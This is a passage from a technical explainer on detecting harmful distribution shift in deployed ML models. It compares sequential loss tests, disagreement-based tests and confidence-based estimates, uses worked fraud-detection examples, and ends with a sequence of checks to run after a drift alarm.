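Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a model's average loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance:

1. Measure the loss on labelled reference data, and compute an upper limit for its true value.
2. As labels arrive, compute a lower limit for the average loss on current data.
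3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

The lower limit remains valid however often the operator checks it, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. Labels may arrive late or for only some records, but the labeled records must be representative, and the loss must have a known maximum.

Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on images they had blurred, moved sideways or covered with zigzag lines. Only the moved images consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although they look the least damaged to a person. On photographs with three levels of fog, only the densest fog consistently did harm. A sensitive test of the inputs could have raised an alarm for all of these changes.

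The choice of loss matters as much as the test. In the earlier label-shift example, missed frauds increased fivefold while accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so a test for a five-point fall in accuracy would probably not raise an alarm. The company could monitor missed frauds as a share of all payments instead. An average over the whole period since release can also hide a recent rise in loss. If the error rate is 2% for 9,000 payments and 10% for the next 1,000, the average is 2.8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a variant that starts a new test at every time step. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies the same kind of test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detection is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

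Some systems can produce their own labels. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) monitor models that estimate how a radio signal changes between a phone and an antenna. They hide some of the known test signals from the model and compare its estimates with what the antenna received. In simulations, the resulting alarm met its target for false alarms in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 after an adjustment for extreme values. But choosing the model with the lowest estimated squared error left 33% to 39% of data blocks with errors, compared with 16% to 17% for a conventional method, so squared error was a poor guide to the errors that mattered to users.

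#### Tests that use a second model or the model's confidence

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a test that needs no labels from the current window. The test trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data but disagree with it on the current records. Agreement takes priority, so with ten current records, each disagreement counts only 1/11 as much as one agreement on a training record, and all ten together count for less than one agreement. The test also trains a second group of classifiers to disagree with the model on fresh reference records. It raises an alarm if disagreement is much easier on the current records than on the reference records, because the training data then do not determine the right predictions for the current records.

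The method can work with as few as ten current records, but it requires the original training data and repeated training. It also assumes covariate shift, so it would miss a reversal of the labels that left the inputs unchanged, because the new classifiers would not disagree with the deployed model any more often. Even a correct alarm does not prove that accuracy has fallen, because the deployed model may be right wherever the new classifiers disagree with it.

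NannyML estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 20% of payments with a fraud probability of 0.2 are fraudulent. If the model lets 1,000 such payments through, NannyML estimates 200 missed frauds. The estimate fails when drift changes the fraud rate at a given score.

*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the model gives to the wrong labels. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 for a group of payments, the predictions are still correct but the model is closer to making mistakes, so the method can detect a change before the error rate rises. However, it needs the correct labels, so it gives no early warning to a company that waits weeks for them.

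Lu and colleagues judged their detector by the accuracy of models that adapted after its alarms. With models that kept learning, one of its three settings came first in 17 of 24 comparisons with older detectors. Models using it reached at most 64.6% accuracy on flight data, while the best of the recent methods reached 70.0%. The detector tests many splits of the recent data without correcting for the number of tests, which raises its false-alarm rate.

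| Method | Labels from the current window | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TV or W1 between inputs | None | Reference data |
| Estimate from confidence | None | Calibrated probabilities |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | None | Labelled training data and two groups of new classifiers |
| Lu and colleagues | For every record used | Predicted probabilities |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | For a representative sample | A loss with a known maximum |

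An input distance still has advantages over the other methods. It is available immediately, needs no assumption about the model, and can show which feature changed and by how much.

### What to do after an alarm

Müller and colleagues recommend checking accuracy first and looking for drift only if accuracy has fallen. This suits an operator who gets the correct labels soon after making predictions. Because a payment company does not get labels quickly, it makes sense for it to start with the checks that don't need them.

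The first question is whether the data are still correct. The March drop in network traffic performance came from the monitoring equipment, and a new model trained on faulty data would learn the fault. The company can look for missing values, changed units, new category codes and recent software updates. If it finds an error, it should repair the data feed before considering a new model.

If the data feed is working correctly, the company can use the distances for separate features to see which inputs have shifted. It should check shifted inputs that strongly affect the fraud score before those the model hardly uses. It should also compare the reading with those from similar days, since the weekend peaks in network traffic did little harm.

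Next, investigators can label a small sample by contacting customers, sampling flagged and unflagged payments separately because frauds are rare. In the earlier example, 38% of flagged payments were frauds. A sample of 200 flagged payments would estimate this share with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a fall to 23%. Estimating missed frauds requires a larger sample. Among 1,000 unflagged payments, about four would be frauds at the original fraud rate of 1%, and 21 after the rise to 5%. Occasional samples are useful even without an alarm, because F1 in the network study also fell while the drift score was low.

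Retraining is the last step, and the new data must include the conditions in which the model failed. In *Severe but Harmless*, a traffic model trained only on weekdays had an average weekend error of 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes. Training on the same amount of data from all days gave an error of 15.4. Adapting Chronos-2 with unlabelled data raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8. If a shift recurs, switching between existing models may be enough. Using a historical average at weekends lowered the error to 21.6 without retraining. Before replacing a fraud model, the company should compare the old and new versions on recent labelled payments that neither was trained on, since some of the resets in Helfstein and Braghetto's experiments made the predictions worse.
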